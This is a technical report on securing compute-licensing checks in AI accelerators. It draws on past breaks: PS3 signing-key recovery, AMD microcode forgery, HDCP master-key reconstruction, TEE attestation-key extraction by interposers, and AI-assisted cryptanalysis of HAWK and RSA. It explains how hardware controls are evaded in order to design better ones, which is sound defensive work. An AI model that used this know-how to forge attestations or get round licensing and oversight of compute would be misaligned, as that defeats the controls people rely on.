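Sony encrypted its signed files, so outsiders could not read the signatures directly. The group spent months breaking into a console by other means and then had the console decrypt the files. Encryption probably delayed the discovery, but it also hid the repeated *r* from anyone who might have warned Sony.

The console may also have lasted because few skilled people wanted to break it. In a transcript of the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, guest speaker Michael Steil points out that Sony originally let owners install the Linux operating system. He argues that hackers mostly want to run their own software, and that they broke the PlayStation 3 about 12 months after Sony began to withdraw that option. The Xbox 360, which had similar protection, also lasted about 12 months. Steil concedes that this correlation isn't proof. If he is right,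 the console's four years unbroken are weak evidence that its protection was strong, and licensed accelerators would attract attackers from the first day.

At the time of the talk, the group still lacked some keys, including the one for signing games. Within two weeks, George Hotz, an American hacker, used a similar technique to extract the console's master key and published it. Every console trusted that key, and Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011) put worldwide sales at more than 41 million. The motion also cited a report that someone had already run a pirated game on an unmodified console. A court ordered Hotz that month to stop distributing his tools, but the key was already public.

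A member of fail0verflow told the BBC that there was "no recovery from this" without new hardware. The slides by bushing and colleagues list two programs at the start of the boot process that Sony could neither update nor revoke. Sony did have revocation lists for later programs, but the console had no one-way fuses to stop an owner from restoring an older list. The Xbox 360 had such fuses to stop owners from restoring older firmware.

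The prediction was too pessimistic. *PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony* (2012), written after a later hack, reported that new firmware had countered the earlier hacks. Sony also ran the network for online games, so it could give owners a reason to install new firmware.

### Forged updates for AMD processors

Microcode is a layer inside a processor that translates each program instruction into simpler steps for the hardware. Makers can update it to fix faults in processors they have already sold (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2020, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*). Someone who can write their own microcode can change how the processor behaves at a level below all its software, so AMD's processors are meant to accept only updates signed by AMD.

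The signature covers the update's hash, so it is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. Suppose the hash were computed by treating each file as one long number and taking the remainder after division by 97. The files 1,000 and 1,097 would both have the hash 30, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

AMD used a far more complicated function called CMAC, but it was still unsuitable for signatures. CMAC is designed for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. Anyone who knows the key can construct different messages with the same result. Every processor needed the same CMAC key to check updates, so extracting it from one would expose them all. Google's researchers reported that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4 (quoted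 by Solar Designer, 2025, in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*).

They could therefore make updates that shared a signature with a genuine one. They could also make their own public keys that a processor accepted as AMD's, because it compared only the CMAC result. Storing AMD's complete public key in the chip, as Petrie proposes for the authoriser's key, would have stopped them from substituting keys but not from forging updates.

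Solar Designer argues that AMD's use of an example key made no difference, though it looks careless. The researchers apparently had the key before they recognised it, and any other fixed key would have led to the same result.

An attacker needs administrator access to the computer, from outside any virtual machine. That is a real obstacle for a criminal on the internet, but the owner of a licensed chip would have this access from the start. As a harmless demonstration, the researchers published an update that makes the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The update also marks the number as invalid, so that properly written software ignores it. A malicious version could leave out that mark and reproduce Sony's mistake on a computer that uses those numbers to make ECDSA signatures.

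Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to computer makers that December. ASUS revealed the flaw's existence in January 2025 by mentioning the fix on a public download page, before Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February. The announcement covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April.

AMD says it has received no reports of the attack in any system, according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* (2025). This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, but an owner who used the attack on their own machine would have no reason to report it. Others can repeat the attack, since Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes tools for running custom microcode on unpatched Zen processors.

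### The fix and the machines that miss it

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the separate security processor in its chips so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load any microcode.

The fix comes as new BIOS firmware, the software that starts the computer, and each computer maker has to supply it for its own products. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice for users of the Linux system, warns that an operating-system update alone cannot fully solve the problem. A machine with the old BIOS also can't verify microcode in the new signature format. The newest microcode it can load from the operating system dates from October 2025, so its owner misses all later fixes. In a licensing scheme, missing those fixes would hardly deter an owner who wants to load forged updates.

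When the fix first surfaced, a member of the mailing list asked whether an attacker could undo it by returning to older software. In the exchange, which Solar Designer quotes, the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy replied that he wasn't sure yet. An earlier AMD flaw shows why the question matters. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) found a mistake in how the security processor of AMD's first Epyc server chips checked the signature on its own operating system. AMD corrected the software, but the faulty versions still had valid signatures. Firmware updates couldn't change the program that could have rejected those versions, because it was built into the chip, and the researchers found no sign that AMD had revoked the key.

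### Errors in signing and errors in checking

The two cases need different repairs.

| | PlayStation 3 | AMD processors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | Making signatures | Checking signatures |
| Private key | Anyone with two signatures could compute it | Stayed secret |
| Correcting the signing software | Protects new keys only | No effect |
| Replacing the private key | Necessary | No effect |
| What each device needs | A new public key | A new checking program |

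Sony could not protect its exposed key by fixing its software, because the old signatures were already on millions of consoles and discs. Storing AMD's private key more securely, or splitting it among seven parties, would not have stopped any forged updates.

Approval by several parties therefore gives less protection than it seems to. In flexHEG, all the parties sign the same hash. If the hash function is as weak as AMD's, an attacker can take an update that all seven parties have signed, make another with the same hash, and reuse all seven signatures.

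In the cost model, attacks like those on Sony and AMD cost a lot to develop and almost nothing per chip. Suppose finding such a flaw takes five researchers a year, at $400,000 each. At the invented profit of $20,000 per chip, the attacker would recover the $2 million after 100 chips.

### Safer signing

Deterministic signing removes the random choice that Sony got wrong. The software computes *t* from the private key and the message with a secure hash function, so different messages get different values of *t*. Signing the same message again produces the same signature, which gives an attacker no new information. Ed25519, a widely used signature method, works this way.

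If *t* is calculated without randomness, signing the same message twice uses the same *t*. An attacker who can disturb the signing device electrically may then get a correct and a faulty signature on that message and compute the key from the pair. Adding fresh randomness to the calculation of *t* makes this much harder, and *t* still changes with the message if the random source fails.

Parties who hold shares of one key can't simply adopt deterministic signing, because they need fresh random numbers for each attempt. In a threshold Schnorr signature, the multiplier *c* depends on the message and every party's random number. If an honest party reused its number whenever it signed the same message, a dishonest partner could ask for a second attempt and change its own number. That would change *c* and give the partner two equations from which to calculate the honest party's share.

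The usual remedy for home-made signing code is to use a tested library. Errors can be much subtler than Sony's, and even a slight bias in *t* can expose a key to an attacker who has many signatures. Until 2024 the login program PuTTY used its own deterministic method to compute *t*, and for one type of key the first nine binary digits of *t* were always zero. About 60 signatures were enough to recover such a key. An authoriser that issued 20 million licences a year would give an attacker far more signatures than that.

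A second computer could also compare each new *r* with all earlier ones before releasing a signature. This would have caught Sony's mistake at the second signature, but not PuTTY's, where *r* did not repeat.

### Safer checking

Outside review might well have caught AMD's error, since a cryptographer who read a one-page description of the check would probably have questioned the use of CMAC. But AMD kept the design secret, and Kollenda and colleagues complained in 2020 that there was little public information about microcode. Secrecy probably helped hide the flaw for about seven years, but in that time AMD sold several more generations of processors that had it.

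Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. It suits signature checks because they are short and have a clear purpose. It would probably have caught an error in Nintendo's Wii, which compared hashes wrongly when it started up. But it might have missed AMD's flaw, because the specification itself may have called for CMAC. To catch such a flaw, the proof has to show that nobody without the private key can make an acceptable update, and it has to state what it assumes about the hash function. That assumption could not have been justified for CMAC, because the key was stored in every processor.

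Even a reviewed and verified checker may have a flaw, so the maker needs a way to replace it. Fail0verflow estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million Wiis before it corrected the hash comparison, and those consoles kept the faulty start-up program. But anyone who can sign a new checker can also remove the check, and some first program must verify the replacement. A sensible compromise for a licensed chip would be to make that first program permanent, very small and formally verified, and keep everything else updatable, with rollback protection.

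If the authoriser withholds licences until a chip attests that it has the new checker, a separate part of the chip, with its own firmware check, should sign the attestation. Otherwise, forged firmware could fake the attestation too.

A safeguard that takes more work is to require two signatures on every update, made with different methods and hash functions and checked by separately written programs. An attacker would then need a flaw in both checks. The second signature would also help if someone broke the mathematics of one method, as happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a candidate standard that its designers then withdrew.

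## HAWK's withdrawal and the choice of a signature algorithm for chips

HAWK is a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the methods in use today. In May 2026, NIST picked it as one of nine candidates for the third round of a contest for new signature standards (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found, working with one researcher. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, which left eight candidates, according to Encryption Consulting.

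No product used HAWK, so its withdrawal did not affect users. But if a chipmaker had built HAWK into an accelerator's permanent start-up program, no update could have removed it. The choice of signature algorithm therefore has to last for years. If a chipmaker finalizes the program in 2027, sells the chip from 2028 to 2030, and customers use each chip for five years, the last ones will still be checking signatures in 2035.

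An attacker who breaks the mathematics of a signature algorithm can compute the private key without stealing it, as was possible with Sony's faulty signatures. If seven parties sign with the same broken algorithm, the attacker can compute all seven keys.

### Sixty hours and $100,000

Experts had reviewed HAWK in two rounds over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the whole attack, including checking it, took about 60 hours of work and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several AI agents read the literature and ran experiments. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

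HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice that greatly shortens the search for the private key. The attack effectively halves the key's strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as safe as before, which removes much of its appeal. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or from about 585,000 years to about three days at an assumed million steps a second. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

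At the invented profit of $20,000 per chip, five chips would repay the $100,000 cost of a successful search, but an attacker would also have to pay for searches that find nothing. Checking the results can also be slow. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to confirm another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the AES cipher. A forger could skip most of the checking by trying a forged signature on a chip.

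### How far the factoring records are from firmware keys

In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds them can work out the private key. In early September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a factor of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but the headline of kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits GPUs and AI agents.

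On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help, and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. This is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running for the full ten days.

Firmware-signing RSA keys are usually between 2,048 and 4,096 bits long. With the best published method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *n* grows roughly in proportion to

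exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)).

The table applies this formula to several key lengths, starting from the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896. The last column assumes that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs.

| Key length, bits | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 30 | 3 hours |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 | 3 days |
| 2,048 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10 million years |
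| 3,072 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 40 trillion years |

An old device with a 1,024-bit key is therefore in real danger from anyone with a large AI cluster, while a 2,048-bit key is still far too large for such a cluster to break. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, gives the same ratio for 2,048 bits and attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. A better factoring method would make the table's lower rows meaningless.

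### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant methods immediately. The agency said in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (NSA, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not name the weak methods, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

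In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concludes that elliptic curves, the mathematics behind ECDSA, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" when used with 256-bit keys. His evidence includes the advisory's list of methods that operators should look for. As quoted in Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026), the list includes EdDSA, the family that Ed25519 belongs to, and ECDSA on any curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack.

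Opinions also differ on RSA. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites a Financial Times report for the view that RSA is unaffected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people after a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk.

A new chip has no good reason to rely on a 256-bit curve alone, so its designer doesn't need to know who is right. If Valsorda is right, though, some of the remedies for other problems are vulnerable too. Ed25519 prevents Sony's mistake of reusing random numbers, and FROST lets several parties share a key, but Ed25519 uses a 256-bit curve and FROST usually does too.

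### Six methods for a permanent check

The table compares typical versions of the main options.

| Method | Signature, bytes | Resists quantum computers? | What the security argument assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-384) | 96 | No | Nobody can reverse multiplication on the curve |
| RSA (3,072 bits) | 384 | No | Nobody can factor the public number |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Certain problems on structured lattices are hard |
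| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 49,856 | Yes | The hash function is sound |
| LMS (32,768 signatures) | 1,620 | Yes | The hash function is sound, and no one-time key signs twice |
| XMSS (1,024 signatures) | 2,500 | Yes | The same as for LMS |

Signature size hardly matters for firmware, since even a 50-kilobyte signature is small compared with a file of several megabytes. It matters more for licences, which the authoriser sends out in the millions, and for designs that build the licence check into the chip's circuits. A long public key is not an obstacle, because the chip can store a hash of the key instead, as Intel Boot Guard does.

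ML-DSA is the most convenient of the quantum-resistant methods, but cryptographers are examining its mathematics more closely than before. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, reports that against ML-DSA itself the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The concern is that security against quantum computers grows much more slowly with key length than designers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm soon, but doesn't know whether this will make real keys easier to break. It still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

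The three hash-based methods need the fewest assumptions. All the other methods hash the message before signing it, so a sufficiently bad flaw in the hash function would undermine them too. This is a strong argument for using a hash-based signature in a check that nobody can change. SLH-DSA looks like the easiest of the three to operate safely, because the signer doesn't have to keep track of used keys.

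### One-time keys and old backups

LMS and XMSS make signatures from one-time keys, each of which must sign only one message. In a simplified example, the message is a number *m* from 0 to 15. The signer picks two secret random values, hashes each one 15 times in a row, and publishes the two results as the public key. To sign *m*, the signer reveals the first value hashed *m* times and the second hashed 15 − *m* times. The checker applies the remaining hashes and compares the results with the public key.

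For *m* = 5, the signer reveals the first value after 5 hashes and the second after 10. A forger who wants to sign 6 can hash the first value once more, but needs the second after only 9 hashes, and nobody can reverse a hash. If the signer now uses the same key to sign 9, the forger also gets the second value after 6 hashes and can then sign 6, 7 and 8.

Real schemes split the message's hash into many such digits. Once a key has signed two messages, a forger can keep changing unimportant bytes in a malicious firmware file until every digit falls within the range that the two signatures make forgeable.

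LMS and XMSS combine many one-time public keys into a single public key by hashing them in pairs, as in the public logs used for web certificates. The signer must record which one-time keys it has used, which is why cryptographers call these schemes stateful. If a maker backs up its signing device after 40 signatures, makes 20 more and then loses the device, the restored backup starts again at key 41, and its next signature reuses a key. Copying the signing key to two sites, as IANA does with the DNS root key, would be just as dangerous if both sites started at the same one-time key.

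Without a backup, however, a maker that loses the device can never sign another update. NIST chose safety over continuity in SP 800-208, its standard for stateful signatures, which requires a hardware module that does not allow the private key to be exported. A maker can still prepare for a loss by generating an independent standby key in another module. Requiring approval from five of seven parties would also help, since no single party would then need a backup.

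Signing firmware uses few one-time keys. A maker that signs ten releases a year would take a century to use up 1,024 of them. An authoriser that signs 20 million licences a year would exhaust even the largest LMS key, which can make about 33.5 million signatures, in 20 months. It could make the key last longer by hashing each minute's licences together in pairs until one hash remains, then signing only that hash. Each chip would receive its licence, the signature and the few hashes needed to connect the two. At one signature a minute, a key that can make about a million signatures would last two years.

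### Two signatures at once, or one in reserve

Requiring two signatures made with different methods helps protect against a broken algorithm as well as against faulty checks. CIRG encourages such hybrids, provided that the methods rest on different mathematics. An ML-DSA-87 signature and an LMS signature would together take 6,247 bytes. The chip has to require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only need to break the weaker algorithm. Pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA is a useful precaution today, but a large quantum computer would break ECDSA and leave only ML-DSA as protection.

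Another hedge is to build a second signature method into the chip and leave it unused until the first one fails. The maker would then send an order, signed with the second method, that disables the first. As with any revocation, the owner of a licensed chip could refuse the order. NSA asks for "cryptographic agility", the ability to change methods later, but its advice is for organisations that want to protect their own equipment. Requiring both signatures from the day the chip leaves the factory is a stronger protection against a hostile owner.

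Requiring both signatures makes the maker more likely to lock itself out, since losing either key stops all updates. As a compromise, each chip could hold three public keys, each for a different signature method, and require valid signatures from any two. Suppose that each method has a 5% chance of being broken during the chip's life, and that the maker has a 5% chance of losing each key, all independently.

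| Rule | Attacker can forge updates | Maker cannot sign updates |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 5% | 5% |
| Two signatures, both required | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Here too, it is doubtful that the methods would fail independently. An AI model good enough to break one may well break another, and LMS and SLH-DSA could both be broken at once if they used the same hash function. A reasonable set of three would be ML-DSA, SLH-DSA with one hash function, and LMS with a different one.

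### US guidance and the hardware that follows it

The NSA tells buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. It also tells them to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. Its approved list, CNSA 2.0, allows LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA-87 for signing firmware. SLH-DSA is a NIST standard but isn't on the list, so a maker that wants to sell to national security agencies can't rely on it alone.

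The list becomes compulsory for new national security purchases on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Neither rule covers an accelerator in a private data centre, but an authoriser could require the same before licensing a new model.

Some suitable hardware designs exist. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google helped to develop, can check an SLH-DSA signature at start-up alongside an ECDSA one. Caliptra, an open-source design for data-centre chips from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is closer to the government list. Its second version checks an ECDSA signature on P-384 together with either an ML-DSA-87 or an LMS signature. Both designs already use hybrids, but each hybrid includes only one quantum-resistant signature.

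A buyer can't infer from Nvidia's involvement in Caliptra which signatures a particular Nvidia accelerator checks. An authoriser would need that information for each model, including whether the chip requires the quantum-resistant signature or merely supports it. If a fuse setting turns on the quantum-resistant check, the maker has to burn that fuse before the chip reaches an owner who would prefer to leave the check off.

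## Secret keys inside devices: HDCP and server processors

A chip that attests to its own condition has to hold a private device key, and its owner, who has physical access to the chip, can try to extract it. The master key used to generate all device keys for HDCP, a copy-protection system for video, became public in 2010. In 2025, academic teams extracted attestation keys from server processors with equipment that cost no more than $1,000.

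### Forty numbers from one secret table

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts video on its way from a player to a television, so that nobody can copy it from the cable. Intel developed it, and an Intel subsidiary supplies device makers with keys. Before a player sends protected video, it checks that the television has a key from this subsidiary, and the two devices agree on a secret number for the encryption.

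In the first version of HDCP, each device has a 40-bit public code with exactly twenty 1s and a private key of 40 secret numbers. The authority calculates every private key from the same secret table, which has 40 rows and 40 columns, by adding together the rows that the device's public code selects.

A toy version has two rows and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
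| Row 2 | 5 | 2 |

A player with the public code 10 gets row 1 as its private key, (3, 5). A television with the code 11 gets the sum of both rows, (8, 7). The two devices exchange codes, and each adds the numbers in its own key at the positions where the other's code has a 1. The player computes 3 + 5 = 8. The television takes only its first number, which is also 8. They now share a number that an eavesdropper can't work out from the codes alone.

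An attacker who extracts both private keys can reconstruct the table. The player's key is row 1, and subtracting it from the television's key gives row 2: (8, 7) − (3, 5) = (5, 2). The attacker can then make a working key for the code 01, which the authority never issued. Extracting the key from a second television with the code 11 would not have helped, because its key is the same as the first one's.

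The real table has 40 unknown rows, so an attacker needs 40 keys whose codes differ in the right way. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed this out in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. In their simulations, 40 randomly chosen devices were enough about 30% of the time, 44 devices 94% of the time, and 50 devices 99.9% of the time. Devices reveal their public codes freely, so an attacker could check that a set was suitable before extracting any keys. After extracting the keys, the attacker would need only seconds on a desktop computer to find the table.

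The attacker might not have to open a device, because makers could buy 10,000 keys for $16,000. At $1.60 each, 50 keys were worth $80. Crosby and colleagues said the authority was selling a large part of its master secret to every customer.

HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they invented their own cryptographic method. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have fitted into 30,000 gates. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so its designer has no reason to save those gates.

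### Nine years from warning to publication

The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson also found the weakness in 2001. He told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but he kept the details to himself for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Despite the warnings, Hollywood was still relying on HDCP five years later, as it had planned to, according to *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP.

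In September 2010, somebody posted the whole table online. Intel tested it and acknowledged that it worked, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Intel thought outsiders had calculated the table, and Chaos Computer Club's *The master key* (2024) supports this. It announces a talk by one of the people responsible, who says they derived the table from public sources and cheap hardware. The speaker, a member of fail0verflow, had also worked out how to compute Sony's PlayStation 3 keys. A team at Stony Brook University later carried out the 2001 attack with keys from 41 monitors, without visibly damaging any of them.

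HDCP has a revocation list, which reaches players on new discs. A player refuses to send video to any device whose code is on the list. This works against copies of a single stolen key, but someone with the table can make a new key whenever the authority revokes an old one.

In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany used the table to decrypt video with about $200 worth of equipment, according to The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011). Even so, Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted little practical effect, because mainstream manufacturers would keep buying official keys. That offers little reassurance for a licensing scheme, which exists to stop the minority who would use forged keys.

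Version 2 of HDCP uses standard encryption, but devices already sold could not switch to it. In 2015, a Chinese company began selling a box that it said converted the newer protection into the older kind. An authoriser would have a similar problem if it gave new chips better device keys but kept accepting the old ones.

### Attestation keys for $1,000 or less

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor in which programs run with encrypted memory. It is meant to keep a customer's data secret even from someone with full control of the computer's software. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor uses a device key to attest that the protection is on and to identify the software that is running. Each processor has its own key, so attackers have no common table to reconstruct.

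Three attacks disclosed in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | The Intel SGX key on which attestation depends, and a way round AMD SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The Intel key behind both SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

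KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Britain, says the attack's module costs less than 50 euros. According to the team's conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the attack also bypasses the firmware defences Intel and AMD introduced after an earlier attack by the same group.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out the other two. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. An authoriser that had based its defences on the earlier figure would have overestimated the attacker's equipment costs at least 170-fold.

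WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit a trade-off in memory encryption. Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of less than 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a secondhand figure of three minutes for TEE.fail. The TEE.fail team used the extracted key to sign a statement containing nonsensical measurements, and the statement passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

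### A genuine statement from somebody else's GPU

TEE.fail also undermines attestation by Nvidia GPUs, although the team did not need to extract a key from one. A GPU doesn't form a complete TEE on its own. According to Intel's documentation, the processor provides the measurements and attestations needed to trust the GPU. With a forged statement from the processor, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran AI workloads without any TEE protection, and the customer's checks still passed.

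A compute licence that names a particular GPU would make this trick less useful. The authoriser might issue a licence on the basis of a borrowed statement, but the licence would work only on the GPU that signed the statement.

It is unclear how well the interposer attacks would work on the accelerators themselves. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer, so reading the traffic between them would probably be much harder. A device key inside the GPU may therefore be safer than the Intel keys were, but the 2025 attacks did not test this.

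### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such physical attacks are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not give them an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out countermeasures because AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP should resist. According to Chutes, a company that runs AI models on confidential GPUs, Nvidia also excludes attacks that use interposers on its GPU boards.

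Intel points out that an optional integrity check on its newer processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption, so TEE.fail will probably work on the affected processors as long as people use them.

The makers' position is reasonable for customers of large cloud companies. The Ritual engineer describes Google data centres with armed guards and biometric checks, where a stranger could hardly attach anything to a server. The position is much less reasonable for blockchain networks that let anyone join with a computer at home. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines.

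A licensing scheme is closer to the second case, because the chip's owner controls the building, the guards and the visitor log. Intel has proposed that data-centre operators sign a statement that a particular processor is in their care. This helps a customer who trusts the operator, but an authoriser that suspects the operator would need the statement to come from someone else, such as an inspector.

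### Version keys and the seed behind them

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone, without an interposer. The attack needs full control of the computer and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an owner has.

AMD had designed these keys to stay secure even if someone broke into old firmware. Each processor has its own secret seed. At start-up, a permanent program hashes the seed repeatedly, more times for older firmware, and passes the result to the firmware. In a simplified version with version numbers up to 255, firmware 9 receives the seed after 246 hashes and firmware 8 receives it after 247. Anyone who breaks into firmware 8 can sign as version 8, but would have to reverse a hash to sign as version 9. An authoriser could therefore trust a statement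 from version 9 even if version 8 had a security flaw.

This protection fails if someone gets the seed, because they can derive the key for every version from it. Shen and Qin found that AMD had protected the fuses that store the seed from being read, but had not properly protected them from being changed. With the seed, they could produce valid statements for any firmware version, including versions the processor wasn't running.

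To reach the fuses, they first used a flaw in the permanent start-up program that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the new attack depends on the older one. That reasoning seems weak. Nobody can correct the permanent program or stop an owner from returning to the vulnerable firmware, so AMD's remedy for the older flaw was to let customers see from the attestation which firmware was running. If the owner has the seed, customers can no longer learn this from the attestation.

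### How many chips one device key can serve

HDCP's main mistake was to calculate all its device keys from one table in a way that anyone with enough keys could reverse. A chipmaker can instead generate an unrelated key for each chip and sign the public half. An attacker who extracted some of those keys, however many, would learn nothing about the others.

Unique keys are less useful if the devices also share a secret. Secret Network gave all its trusted machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's own key, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the entire network's confidential data.

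The maker may also keep a copy of the device secrets. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD do, though he admits this is speculation. There is some indirect evidence for AMD, which supplies a certificate for each combination of firmware versions. On Milan, three layers with 256 possible versions each give nearly 17 million combinations per processor, so AMD presumably calculates the keys as needed. To do that, it would have to keep the seeds or something equivalent. A thief who broke into that store could get the secrets without opening any processors.

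Even if each chip has its own key, an attacker who extracts one can make many computers pose as that chip, because software on any computer can sign with the key. How much this helps the attacker depends on what the licence contains.

| Design | What one extracted device key allows |
|---|---|
| All chips have the same device key | False statements about every chip |
| Each chip has its own key, and the licence contains only a nonce | Licences for any number of unapproved chips, until the authoriser notices |
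| Each chip has its own key, and the licence contains a nonce and the chip's identity | False statements about one chip |

In the middle row, an unapproved chip generates a nonce, and its owner signs the request with an approved chip's key. The authoriser then returns a licence that the unapproved chip accepts. Adding the chip's identity prevents this with almost no overhead. If a design must omit the identity, the authoriser can at least count the requests signed with each key. A chip on 18-day licences makes about 20 requests a year, so a key used for 1,000 impostors would sign about 20,000. A limit of 40 a year would allow for restarts and leave room for only one impostor alongside the real chip.

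If each key covers only one chip, an owner who wants to lie about 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys. At TEE.fail's rate of 15 minutes per key, this would take 104 days on one workbench running day and night, or less than 11 days on ten. If extraction from accelerators became that quick, unique keys would slow down a large operation without stopping it. They would hardly slow a software attack like Shen and Qin's, since the owner could run it on thousands of machines at once.

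### Revoking a device key

A device key is much easier to revoke than a signing key. The authoriser checks attestations on its own server, so it can delete the key from its register without sending anything to the chips. HDCP's authority, by contrast, had to get its revocation list into millions of players.

The authoriser has to notice the theft before it can revoke the key. It can detect two chips using the same identity at once, but an owner who extracts a key only to make false reports about that same chip creates no duplicate. Revocation also may not stop the chip. If the owner has been hiding that the chip runs old firmware without a licence check, it will keep running without licences, and the authoriser will have learned only where to send an inspector.

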